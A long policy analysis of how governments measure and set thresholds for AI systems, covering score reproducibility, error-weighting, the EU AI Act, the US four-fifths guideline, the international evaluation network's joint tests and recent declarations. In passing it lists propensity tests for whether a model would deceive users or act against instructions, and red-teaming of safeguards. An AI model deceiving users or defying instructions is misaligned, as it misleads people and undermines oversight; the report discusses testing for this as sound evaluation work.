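| Transcript review | reads failed and unusual runs | software faults, cheating, refusals and misunderstood instructions |

The Network recommends always using the same scoring rules and graders for the answers being compared. A protocol can allow different prompts for different models if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one may not suit another. Varying the prompts is reasonable for a single laboratory, but it makes the results depend on the tester's skill, as the SQuAD2.0 scores show. Laboratories that want to measure reproducibility would need to agree on the prompts, or at least on how much time each may spend improving them.

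A laboratory that tries 50 prompts and reports the best score on the same questions will probably overstate how well the model would do on new ones. Using separate items for tuning and final scoring prevents this common mistake. The July document suggests using two to five items for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. In a small test of 156 tasks, this would leave only 31 to 47 for the final score, and the margin of error would grow from 8 points to between 14 and 18. The document calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that testers with many items can use a smaller share for tuning.

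Recording a setting lets another laboratory copy it or work out why the scores differ, though it doesn't control the setting. The full logs are useful when the settings look the same but the scores differ. Without them, the institutes in the first joint test would have known that something was wrong with their GSM8K scores but not what.

Hosting faults are harder to detect. A host might run a compressed version of a model or set it up incorrectly, and if every laboratory used that host, they could all agree on a score that was too low. The July document recommends checking that results on the early set of items are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores. But on a set of five yes-or-no items, each answer changes the score by 20 points, so this check would catch only severe faults. A larger set would work better, as long as the laboratory didn't also use it for the final score.

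Comparing results with published scores can also create false agreement. A laboratory might look hard for mistakes when its score seems too low and stop looking once the score matches the published one. To reduce this risk, each laboratory could commit to its method in advance and submit its score before seeing the others'. The teams in the first joint test discussed registering their experiments beforehand, which the July document calls best practice. Laboratories could still debug together afterwards, as long as they published both the original and the corrected scores. The original scores would show how much independent laboratories are likely to differ, and the corrected scores would show how much of that gap joint debugging can remove.

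## Deciding what score is good enough

Even when every laboratory gets the same score for a product, someone has to decide whether it may go on sale. A metric produces the score, and a threshold determines the response, such as a ban, more tests or added safeguards. Two governments can accept the same score and decide differently because they weigh mistakes differently.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

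Suppose a program looks at a photograph of a mole and gives the probability that it is cancerous. A clinic has to choose the probability at which it will send the patient to a specialist. Sending a patient with a harmless mole is a false alarm, which costs C_FP. Failing to send a patient with cancer is a miss, which costs C_FN. If the probability of cancer is p, the expected costs are:

- sending the patient: (1 − p) × C_FP
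- not sending the patient: p × C_FN

Sending the patient is the better choice when the second cost is higher than the first, which happens when

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

A country that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability of a problem reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, while a country that considers them equally bad should act at 50%.

Here are invented results for 1,000 photographs, of which 120 show cancer.

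| Probability given by the program | Photographs | Cancerous |
|---|---|---|
| under 10% | 700 | 10 |
| 10–50% | 200 | 40 |
| over 50% | 100 | 70 |

With a threshold of 10%, clinics would miss 10 cancers and send 190 patients to a specialist unnecessarily. With a threshold of 50%, they would miss 50 cancers and send only 30 patients unnecessarily. If a miss counts nine times as much as an unnecessary referral, the weighted totals are 280 and 480, so the lower threshold is better. If the two errors count equally, the totals are 200 and 80, so the higher threshold is better.

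A single accuracy figure hides this choice. Accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, so it favors the higher threshold, with which the clinics' decisions would be right for 92% of the photographs, compared with 80% for the lower one. Governments that agree to compare programs by accuracy have accepted equal weights, perhaps without noticing.

The same reasoning applies to approving a product. If regulators in both countries think there is a 30% chance that a chatbot will cause serious harm, the first country should keep it off the market and the second should allow it. In practice, regulators rarely have such an estimate. Acceptable answers to 90% of test prompts do not imply a 10% chance of serious harm, and regulators would need evidence from real use to connect the two figures. They may also have better options than approving or rejecting the chatbot, such as a supervised trial.

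### Acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the Act treats trustworthiness as acceptable risk. They examined the European Commission's proposal, which banned uses with "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and policing.

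Their first objection is that this divides systems sharply into trustworthy and untrustworthy before anyone has used them. In their view, trustworthiness has to be established and maintained over time through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and it depends on the institution using the system as well as on the technology.

They also object to who decides what is acceptable. This is a value judgement, and the proposal left it mostly to developers, who want to sell their systems. The people affected may see the risks differently, and they often have no choice about using a public service. For example, a welfare office could buy a fraud-detection program whose developer considers the number of wrongful investigations acceptable, even though benefit claimants would not.

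The best reply to the first objection is that whether a product can go on sale is a yes-or-no decision, so the law needs a cutoff even if trustworthiness is a matter of degree. The law can still require checks afterwards. Article 9 of the final Act, as published online by the Future of Life Institute, describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that takes account of data collected after a system goes on sale.

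Ho and Caals (2024) defend a broader reading of the Act in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*. They regard its requirements as proxies for trustworthiness within a system that divides oversight among developers, the organisations that use AI, national governments and EU bodies. They expect the proxies to change as regulators learn, for instance from supervised trials. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) adds that the legal notion of trustworthiness differs from personal and ethical ones. On this view, a company that meets the Act's requirements has shown something useful, but less than the everyday meaning of "trustworthy" suggests.

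This is a good answer about where to set the threshold but a weaker one about who sets it. The final Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who makes that judgment. In practice, the developer judges first, since it runs the risk management. Laux and colleagues note that for many high-risk systems, the developer can also choose between checking its own compliance and hiring an outside auditor. Authorities can intervene later if they find that a system presents a risk.

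How far developers must reduce risks is also open to interpretation. The Commission's proposal required them to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, while others wanted a standard of reasonableness. The final text requires reduction "as far as technically feasible". If another year of work would remove a tiny remaining risk from a hiring tool, a strict reading would require that work, though a reasonable person might think it a waste. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) defends the reasonableness standard but warns that judgements about what is reasonable won't make AI more trustworthy unless the people making them have legitimacy.

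Laux and colleagues recommend more public participation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023). To apply the rule for weighing errors, engineers could estimate how often a fraud-detection program accuses honest claimants and how often it misses fraud, while claimants and taxpayers help decide how many false accusations are as bad as one missed fraud.

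Nobody has had to apply these rules yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. It says one reason for the delay was to give companies time to get the necessary standards.

### "Appropriate" accuracy

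The Act also requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but sets no figure. This makes sense for a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices, since 95% accuracy might be excellent for one and unacceptable for the other. Developers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. They must therefore choose the pass mark before they see the score, but they can still set it low.

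Article 9 doesn't specify how certain a test result must be. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) had already criticized the draft Act for not mentioning the randomness of statistical testing. A developer who tests 50 cases and one who tests 5,000 could both report meeting a 95% threshold, although the first result is much weaker evidence.

An assessor can also judge a system without giving it a single overall score. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, considers each important quality separately. An application can't count as trustworthy if the remaining risk for any of these qualities is unacceptable, so good privacy can't make up for unfair decisions. Someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable. If some risks are more than negligible, the developer has to show that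 they result from hard-to-avoid conflicts between goals.

### The four-fifths guideline

The United States has had a numerical threshold for unequal hiring since 1978, when four federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 2024). If the share of applicants an employer selects from one group is less than four-fifths of the share selected from the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on people of a certain race, sex or ethnic group.

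Suppose an AI tool selects 50% of male applicants and 32% of female applicants. The ratio is 32 ÷ 50 = 0.64, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The tool would have to select at least 40% of the women to reach it.

Under the guidelines, an employer whose method falls short can still defend it by showing that it is a valid way to choose people for the job. The agencies may also disregard a gap that rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. If 50 men and 50 women had applied, the tool would have selected 25 men and 16 women, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. With 500 of each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A gap small enough to pass can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

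The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. If a tool selects 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, above the threshold. But the tool rejects 20% of women and 5% of men, so women are four times as likely to be rejected.

The rules can also miss problems with AI tools that handle only the first stage of hiring, because the agencies usually won't examine the parts of a hiring process that has no adverse impact overall. A tool that rejects too many women could escape attention if interviewers later favour the women who remain. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing rules might apply to AI hiring tools, but those rules are now in doubt.

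In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It objected that they can make employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, and so push employers to take race into account. It cited New Haven's fire department, which took race-based action after white firefighters outperformed others on a promotion exam. The Supreme Court held that this action was itself unlawful discrimination. The older argument for the guidelines comes from a 1971 case in which the Court found that an employer's requirements could be "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" even without intent to discriminate.

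The opinion acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect, and later that month the White House's regulatory office extended their record-keeping requirements to June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). The OPM, which manages the federal workforce, has since removed the guidelines from its hiring rules. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the National Law Review reported that it had not yet issued the final rule. It appears not to have done so by early December.

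Employers still can't ignore the guideline. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend the underlying law or end private lawsuits or claims under state law. Even without the threshold, the ratio in the example would still be 0.64, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

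### Capability thresholds

On tests of dangerous abilities, a high score is a bad result. A capability threshold is the point at which a model becomes capable enough to need stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set this threshold for biology at the point where a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company committed to having sufficient safeguards before releasing such a model.

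A benchmark alone usually can't show that a model has crossed this kind of threshold. A model that fails easy questions about laboratory work is probably below it, but if a model answers hard ones, testers still don't know whether a novice could use the answers. They could compare novices working with and without the model on a similar, harmless task, but someone would then have to decide how much improvement is "meaningful".

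Some legislators have chosen a figure that is easier to check. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A regulator can estimate this number without testing the model, but an efficiently trained model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

| Threshold | Where the line is | Who draws it | Consequence of crossing or missing it |
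|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard for generative AI | 90% of sampled content free of listed risks | state standards body | the model doesn't meet the standard |
| AI Act, accuracy of high-risk systems | "appropriate" | mainly the developer, at first | the system may not go on sale in the EU |
| US four-fifths guideline | 80% of the highest group's selection rate | federal agencies | the employer may have to justify its method |
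| AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ training calculations | EU legislators | the developer may have extra duties |
| OpenAI's biology threshold (2025) | meaningful help to novices | the company | the model needs stronger safeguards before release |

Outsiders can check numerical thresholds more easily, but each applies to only a rough substitute for what people care about. Standards worded as "appropriate" or "meaningful" come closer to that concern, but they leave more of the judgement to the company that wants to sell the product.

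### Common or national thresholds

Without common thresholds, governments might compete to attract AI companies by lowering their pass marks, although a company that wants to sell everywhere may design its product for the strictest large market. The case for common thresholds is stronger when harm crosses borders. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers countries that would never have approved it. Shared warning levels would also save time in an emergency, because governments wouldn't have to argue about whether a score was alarming. The September 2026 call by leaders and ministers from 21 countries reflects this concern.

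The main argument for national thresholds is democratic. Technical tests can measure how many cancers a program misses, but they can't settle how many unnecessary appointments are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer. Countries have also chosen different measures of fairness, and a single program often can't satisfy them all at once.

Even countries with the same values may need different thresholds, because they use systems in different conditions. Suppose a second country has only 12 cancers per 1,000 photographs instead of 120, and the program detects them equally well. With the 10% threshold, it would miss about 1 cancer and raise about 213 false alarms. With the 50% threshold, it would miss about 5 and raise about 34. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is equivalent to 222 false alarms at the 10% threshold and 79 at the 50% threshold, so this country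 should choose the higher threshold, although the first country should choose the lower one. Because cancer is rarer in the second country, the program's stated probabilities would be too high for its patients. A shortage of specialists would be another reason to avoid false alarms, since every unnecessary appointment delays another patient.

Another risk of a common threshold is that the country it came from may later reject it. If other countries had adopted the four-fifths guideline from the United States, they would now have to decide whether to keep a threshold that the American government considers unconstitutional.

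If a country chooses a bad threshold for a hiring tool or an app that checks moles for cancer, most of the harm falls on that country. Common thresholds therefore seem most useful for the few capabilities that could cause serious harm across borders. Even for those, governments would probably agree more easily on a warning level that leads to urgent talks than on one that leads to a ban.

### Publishing the full result

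Governments that want different thresholds can still share the tests. They could publish the number of misses and false alarms at several thresholds, broken down by group of people, along with the number of test items and how much the results vary between runs and laboratories. Each country could then decide how much weight to give misses and false alarms, and adjust for how common the problem is there.

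Publishing the uncertainty matters because countries may also differ on whether to pass a system when the result is uncertain. Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 92% of 200 prompts, and two countries both have a pass mark of 90%. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 88% to 96%. A cautious country might fail the chatbot because it requires the whole range to be above 90%, while the other might pass it because it rejects products only when the whole range is below 90%. With the same score on about 700 prompts, the chatbot would just about satisfy both countries.

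Companies would still face several pass marks under this arrangement, but they wouldn't have to repeat the test for each one. A small state without the staff to choose its own pass mark could copy a neighbour's and see from the published table how many errors to expect. The approach works less well for tests of dangerous capabilities, because governments may have to keep the details secret.

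## What international talks about measurement can achieve

Governments that can't agree on rules for AI systems can still ask their technical staff to agree on how to measure them. Suppose one country wants to stop chatbots from giving medical advice and another wants to allow it. Both would like to know how often a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and their testers could agree on how to measure this without either government changing its policy.

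Talks about measurement will probably go better than talks about rules. Testers can often settle a disagreement with evidence, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did when they traced their different mathematics scores to their software. Agreement also doesn't require any parliament to pass a law. The results may also survive a change of government, because a minister who rejects a predecessor's AI laws may still want to know what AI systems can do.

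Critics reply that choosing what to measure is already political. Adan and colleagues draw on the work of Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who argued that standards and classifications build in some people's assumptions and push others aside. In the medical example, counting only dangerous doses favours the ban because it leaves out patients who got useful advice and had no doctor to ask. A country with few doctors would want to count those patients too.

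This objection is right about only some decisions. How a program should extract an answer from a model's text has little to do with anyone's values, and testers in most countries would probably accept the same method. Values matter much more in deciding what counts as harm and which mistakes to count. Talks can therefore stay technical only until negotiators have to decide what counts as harm, which they can't put off for long if they want a metric of trustworthiness. The Network has now tried the approach for two years.

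### How the Network dropped "safety"

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST credits its own AI centre, CAISI, with founding it. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego and confirmed its current name, which refers to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety. Britain became coordinator at the same time. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science to keep up with the technology, but did not explain why "safety" in particular was dropped. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress",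 and the government linked public trust to wider use of AI, new jobs and business growth.

American officials described their aims differently. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI's work in the Network followed from these instructions. CAISI wanted technical practices that would promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It would also "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

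The difference supports both sides of the argument about measurement. Two governments with different aims could endorse the same technical work, as supporters of the approach would predict. But NIST expects the practices themselves to reflect American values, which is close to what the critics say.

The narrower agenda may have helped to keep the United States involved, though nothing published shows that it did. The country took no part in the third joint test, in July 2025, but CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting five months later.

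### Eight points of agreement

In February 2026 the members published eight points they agreed on. UK AISI noted that the list was not exhaustive. Each point leaves a decision to whoever runs or uses the test.

| Agreed point | A decision it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Set a clear objective before designing or running an evaluation | which objectives matter most |
| Be open about methods, so that others can in principle repeat the work | what to keep secret |
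| Choose test conditions that suit the purpose, such as a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use | which of these a regulator needs |
| Build in quality checks, such as reading transcripts | how much checking is enough |
| Report each evaluation separately | whether anyone may combine the results into one grade |
| Make the main findings easy for non-specialists to understand | how to do this without creating a league table |
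| Strengthen validity, with estimates of uncertainty and realistic conditions | how much uncertainty is acceptable |
| Consider different languages and cultures | which languages, and who checks them |

None of the points specifies a harm, a benchmark or a pass mark. That probably made them easier to agree on, and testers in Beijing could accept most of them too. They are still worth writing down, because many testers don't follow them. For example, few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests. A government could cite the seventh point when it asks a foreign laboratory for a margin of error.

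NIST described the list as a preliminary consensus that reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. That overlap doesn't make the points wrong, but a country that wants to influence such a list should probably bring its own draft.

### Five open questions

The members also published five questions that they had not settled:

- Should evaluators start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm?
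- What should they prioritise when money, people and time are short?
- What information should they share?
- How flexible should templates for their reports be?
- How should they test whole AI systems and not just models?

By July, institutes in France, Canada and Singapore had each written a paper on one of these questions. The EU's AI Office also contributed a post, which the Canadian paper cites on how to specify the risks a test addresses. The papers don't commit the other members to anything.

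France's institute, INESIA, addressed the question of priorities. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA wants evaluators to start by identifying the decision their work will inform, who will make it and which results would change it. They should then run light tests and look more closely only if those tests find something. This is sensible advice for one institute, but it doesn't give ten institutes a common list of priorities, because their governments have different decisions to make. An EU official enforcing the AI Act needs different evidence from a ministry choosing a chatbot for its staff.

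Staff of the EU's AI Office and the Commission's research centre have looked at the related problem of how much testing the law should demand of companies. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes their aim as finding evaluations that give useful information about risks without overburdening developers. The Network's July guidance still lists priorities for evaluators with few resources as an open question.

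Canada's guidance on sharing is more detailed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government's innovation and industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default. It says evaluators should publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model or system and its settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

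Some information should stay private. ISED's examples are questions about weapons or cyberattacks, successful jailbreaking methods, and test items that could end up in training data. Evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of their test items to limit this contamination, and ISED thinks impartial bodies such as the Network's members are well placed to keep them. It suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developers who have to fix the faults.

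ISED names the Network's members as examples of bodies that could receive jailbreak methods. If evaluators follow this advice, membership will affect how much evidence a country sees. Kenya, a member, could learn how a jailbreak worked, while non-members such as India or Brazil might get only a general description, even though their citizens use the same chatbots.

Even members of the Network may not share everything with one another. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International*, argued that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Those two institutes are in a special position because leading AI companies are based in their countries.

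ISED also expects evaluators to use report templates more, but wants the templates to stay flexible because overly rigid ones could encourage people to game them. This leaves the original question of how flexible they should be largely unanswered.

Singapore took on the difference between models and systems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) uses the example of invented facts. A general model might make up a historical event, while a customer service chatbot might make up a refund policy, and an agent might go on to pay the wrong refund. Evaluators should therefore access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, and use test cases based on its real purpose. They should check both an agent's result and how the agent got it.

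The institute offers two ways to set a pass mark when no universal standard exists. Evaluators can identify failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur and require the developer to fix every one they find. They can also compare the system with an earlier version, with people doing the same job or with similar systems. Both methods involve a value judgement. Someone has to decide which failures are unacceptable, or whether the comparison sets a high enough standard, since an earlier version may have been bad.

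Singapore's advice also makes international comparison harder, as the institute recognises. Evaluators can learn a lot about one airline's chatbot from a test built around that airline's refund policy, but very little about another airline's chatbot. A standard benchmark makes comparison easier but gives them less information about how each chatbot performs in its own setting. The institute wants shared reporting standards that would allow meaningful comparisons without ignoring context, but it says evaluators still need to develop them.

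### What the July guidance leaves out

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had just completed its first guidance for independent testers when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* covers automated tests, mostly of what the models can do, and assumes that testers will use existing benchmarks. The table shows what the members left out and why a government might want it.

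| Left out | Example of a question it could help to answer |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming, including automated tests of refusals | Can a criminal get round the chatbot's safeguards? |
| Tests of agents | Does the agent pay the right person? |
| Propensity tests | How likely is the model to deceive a user? |
| Human uplift studies | Could a novice do more damage with the model than with a search engine? |
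| Assessment by experts | Is the model's legal work up to a professional standard? |
| Open-world evaluations | How does the AI perform outside a controlled test? |
| Building new tests | How can testers examine a risk that no benchmark covers? |
| Interpretation of results | Is this score good enough? |

These gaps include most of what people usually mean by trustworthiness. A laboratory that followed the guidance perfectly could learn that a model is excellent at chemistry, but not whether it would help someone poison people.

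The Network had practical reasons for starting with automated tests, which are likely to be among the first that a new testing organisation runs and are fairly cheap to repeat on many models. The guidance refers readers elsewhere for agents and uplift studies, and the Network may cover the missing areas later. UK AISI reports that the next round of work will focus particularly on agents.

The members have also gone further in practice than in their guidance. Their second joint test included jailbreaks and their third tested agents, so governments can evidently run such tests together before they agree on how everyone should run them. That agreement may take time, because even reviewers who spoke the same language sometimes disagreed in the joint tests about whether an answer was harmful.

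The guidance warns that automating scoring can push testers towards things that a machine can easily score, even if these are only substitutes for what the testers care about. This is a technical version of the political objection. Deception or bad advice can disappear from a common metric just because it is harder to score than chemistry, even if nobody decides that it is unimportant.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

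If measurement involves political choices, it matters which countries make them. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues published a study of every member's role in the Network's three joint tests. They used published reports to make one record for each institute in each test. The Network had the same ten members throughout, but the United States missed the third test, so there were 29 records.

For each record, they noted whether the institute helped to design the test, whether it ran any models, how it got access to them, how well the test worked in its language, and what credit it received. They distinguished two kinds of influence over test design. An institute with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. One with content authority adds tasks, data or translations under others' rules.

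The report on the first test names only the three countries that led it (the United States, Britain and Singapore), so seven of the 29 records have no documented role. The table shows what each institute did in the other two tests.

| Institute | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | led the language strand and ran the models | led the fraud and data leak strand and ran the models |
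| United Kingdom | led the cybersecurity strand and ran the models | the same |
| Japan | helped to lead the language strand and ran its own tests | translated, reviewed and analysed answers |
| Australia | ran its own tests in Mandarin | added metrics and ran cybersecurity tests |
| France | supplied a cybersecurity benchmark | added tasks and ran its own tests |
| South Korea | translated, reviewed and analysed answers | tried other temperatures and model sizes |
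| EU AI Office | commented on the work | ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | translated, reviewed and analysed answers | the same |
| Kenya | reviewed and analysed answers | added tasks, but has no record of running models |
| United States | commented on the cybersecurity analysis | did not take part |

As well as running models, the leaders built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and Britain did so in all three.

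Kenya's role grew in the third test, when its staff built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. Only Kenya and France contributed new tasks without leading part of the test. Kenya gained authority over the content of its tasks but not over the testing framework, because Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform with its own scoring instructions.

National income doesn't fully explain this pattern, because Canada is rich and has no record of running a model either. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Canada or Kenya chose its role or lacked an alternative. They also warn that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing record doesn't prove that an institute did nothing.

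The study shows a weakness in the arrangement, which is that the people best placed to notice the LLM judges' errors had the least power to correct them. In the third test the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could spot mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the judges, and India has no institute in the Network. The judges might have done badly in these languages whoever was in charge, since there is less written material online to train them on. The study doesn't show that Singapore or Britain used its position to favour anyone.

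Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including its metrics and scoring. Participants should also get computing power and direct access to models, under written terms that last several years, and keep the right to reuse the tests they helped build. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but, according to public records, no dedicated computing power.

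Some of this would cost little. The leaders could give Kenya the right to reuse the tasks and tools without buying any hardware, then ask it to repeat part of a test on its own. This would also provide the comparison between laboratories that the joint tests have mostly lacked.

### Exchanges with China

China is not a member of the Network, although its companies make many of the most widely used open models. It seems unlikely to be invited while the United States is a member and describes countering authoritarian influence as one of its aims. Most of the documented exchange with China on testing has therefore been unofficial.

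On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, held a closed workshop in Singapore with the AI Verify Foundation, which supports Singapore's testing toolkit. More than 20 researchers and other specialists from over six countries discussed how to identify, measure, reduce and monitor risks. The published summary doesn't attribute views to individuals, and the organisers say that not every participant endorsed all of it.

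The summary suggests that it might be too early for formal testing standards and that different approaches should develop for a while first. Its most practical proposal is that countries jointly develop open test suites, which regulators could use under their own laws. The participants also thought that views of AI risk around the world were basically compatible, even though institutions in different regions emphasise different risks. They favoured leaving ordinary risk assessment to national governments and using international cooperation for catastrophic risks and clear red lines.

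The workshop produced a summary rather than a test, so it is weak evidence that Chinese and foreign laboratories could agree on a score. Participants in a private discussion can also accept general statements that their governments would reject.

A second exchange, also in Singapore, produced *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which sets out research priorities for AI safety, including how to verify that a system works as specified. Two of the eight experts on the planning committee were from Tsinghua University in Beijing. This shows that researchers from China and the West can agree on what to study, though that is easier than agreeing on what to measure.

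An open test suite would be a reasonable next step. In 2025 American and Chinese testers each examined DeepSeek's R1 and published figures that nobody could compare. With a shared set of harmful requests and one scoring rule, each side could have tested R1 in its own laboratory without exchanging secrets. The testers would have had to leave out political questions on which the two governments want opposite answers.

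This approach doesn't extend to the gravest risks, because tests for those have to stay secret and the American and Chinese governments both have reasons not to share them even privately. An American and a Chinese laboratory could therefore cooperate most easily on ordinary harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice. It would remain hardest to compare results on dangerous capabilities, where other countries have the most to lose from a mistake.

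### What political leaders have asked for

The Network has worked only on methods, but political leaders have asked for more. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published, appeared on 21 September, signed by leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc reports that the number of countries had reached 21 by the next day. The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November, and the Dutch government published its text. The two texts differ in their requests on evaluation.

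| | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | companies should make it mandatory | no specific requirement |
| Outside evaluators | should get enough access to assess the risks | developers will support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Common methods | governments and regional bodies should develop and coordinate common standards | signatories will establish a common framework, with shared technical standards, tools and methods |
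| Publication | shared reporting of serious safety incidents | non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a public repository |
| Other countries | every region should have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | the Network and similar bodies can make methods and results more comparable and accessible |
| New institution | UN members should explore creating one | none proposed |

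The September text is stricter about testing, but its signatories are mostly asking companies and other governments to act. The Paris text is less strict but includes commitments by some developers. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now gives outsiders little access could argue that it already complies.

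The first 20 countries to support the September call were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. Britain, France and Japan signed in Paris seven weeks later, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.

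The companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

Canada is the only member of the Network that signed both texts, and the United States signed neither. Yet the ten-member Network has agreed on eight points about evaluation. This is probably the best evidence for confining talks to measurement, since insisting on mandatory testing would have lost the Network several members, including its founder. The drawback is that the eight points don't oblige anyone to test anything.

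The Network's guidance doesn't yet provide what the political texts would need. The signatories in Paris want to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems. Automated tests of a model's knowledge can help assess the risk of misuse. But governments also need red-teaming to learn whether a model's safeguards hold, tests of propensities and agents to learn whether it would act against instructions, and uplift studies to learn how much it would help a novice. The July guidance covers none of these methods.

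The Paris signatories also gave no date for the common framework and didn't say who will build or pay for the public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. The EU and the United States planned a repository of metrics in 2022, but there is no sign that they built it. A named host and a first set of published results would be better evidence of progress than another declaration.

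The UN Security Council met on AI on 23 September, two days after the call appeared. The Paris signatories list that meeting as part of the groundwork for their declaration but do not propose a UN body themselves.

Another opportunity may come through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and India. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the group. Negotiators could start from the Network's eight points, which don't require any government to change its laws. Agreeing on which harms to test for would be much harder, and harder still if the tests were mandatory.

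## Writing metrics into standards and having results accepted abroad

Nobody has to follow the Network's guidance. A government that wants to require a test could put the method into law, but few legislators can specify how to score a chatbot, so laws usually leave such details to technical standards. A standard sets out the method in a text that regulators, courts and parties to a contract can cite. Another country may still reject the results if it doesn't trust the laboratory that produced them.

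### How ISO and IEC make a standard

SC 42 is the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. Its members are national standards bodies, and those that commit to participating actively are called P-members. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Norwegian training course for people who work on standards, describes six stages in developing a standard.

| Stage | What happens | Time for the vote |
|---|---|---|
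| Proposal | members decide whether to start the project | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 |
| Preparation | experts in a working group write a draft | no vote |
| Committee | committee members comment on the draft | usually 8 weeks, but the committee can skip this stage |
| Enquiry | all national members vote and comment | 12 weeks, after 8 weeks for translation |
| Approval | members vote on the final text | 8 weeks, but the default is to skip this stage |
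| Publication | ISO edits and publishes the text | no vote |

The default timetable allows a project 24 months to reach the enquiry stage and up to 36 months in all. These periods begin only when members approve the proposal, according to an ISO planning chart. A project that keeps missing its dates risks cancellation.

Standards bodies aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group concerned. The drafters must try to reconcile conflicting arguments, but they don't need unanimity.

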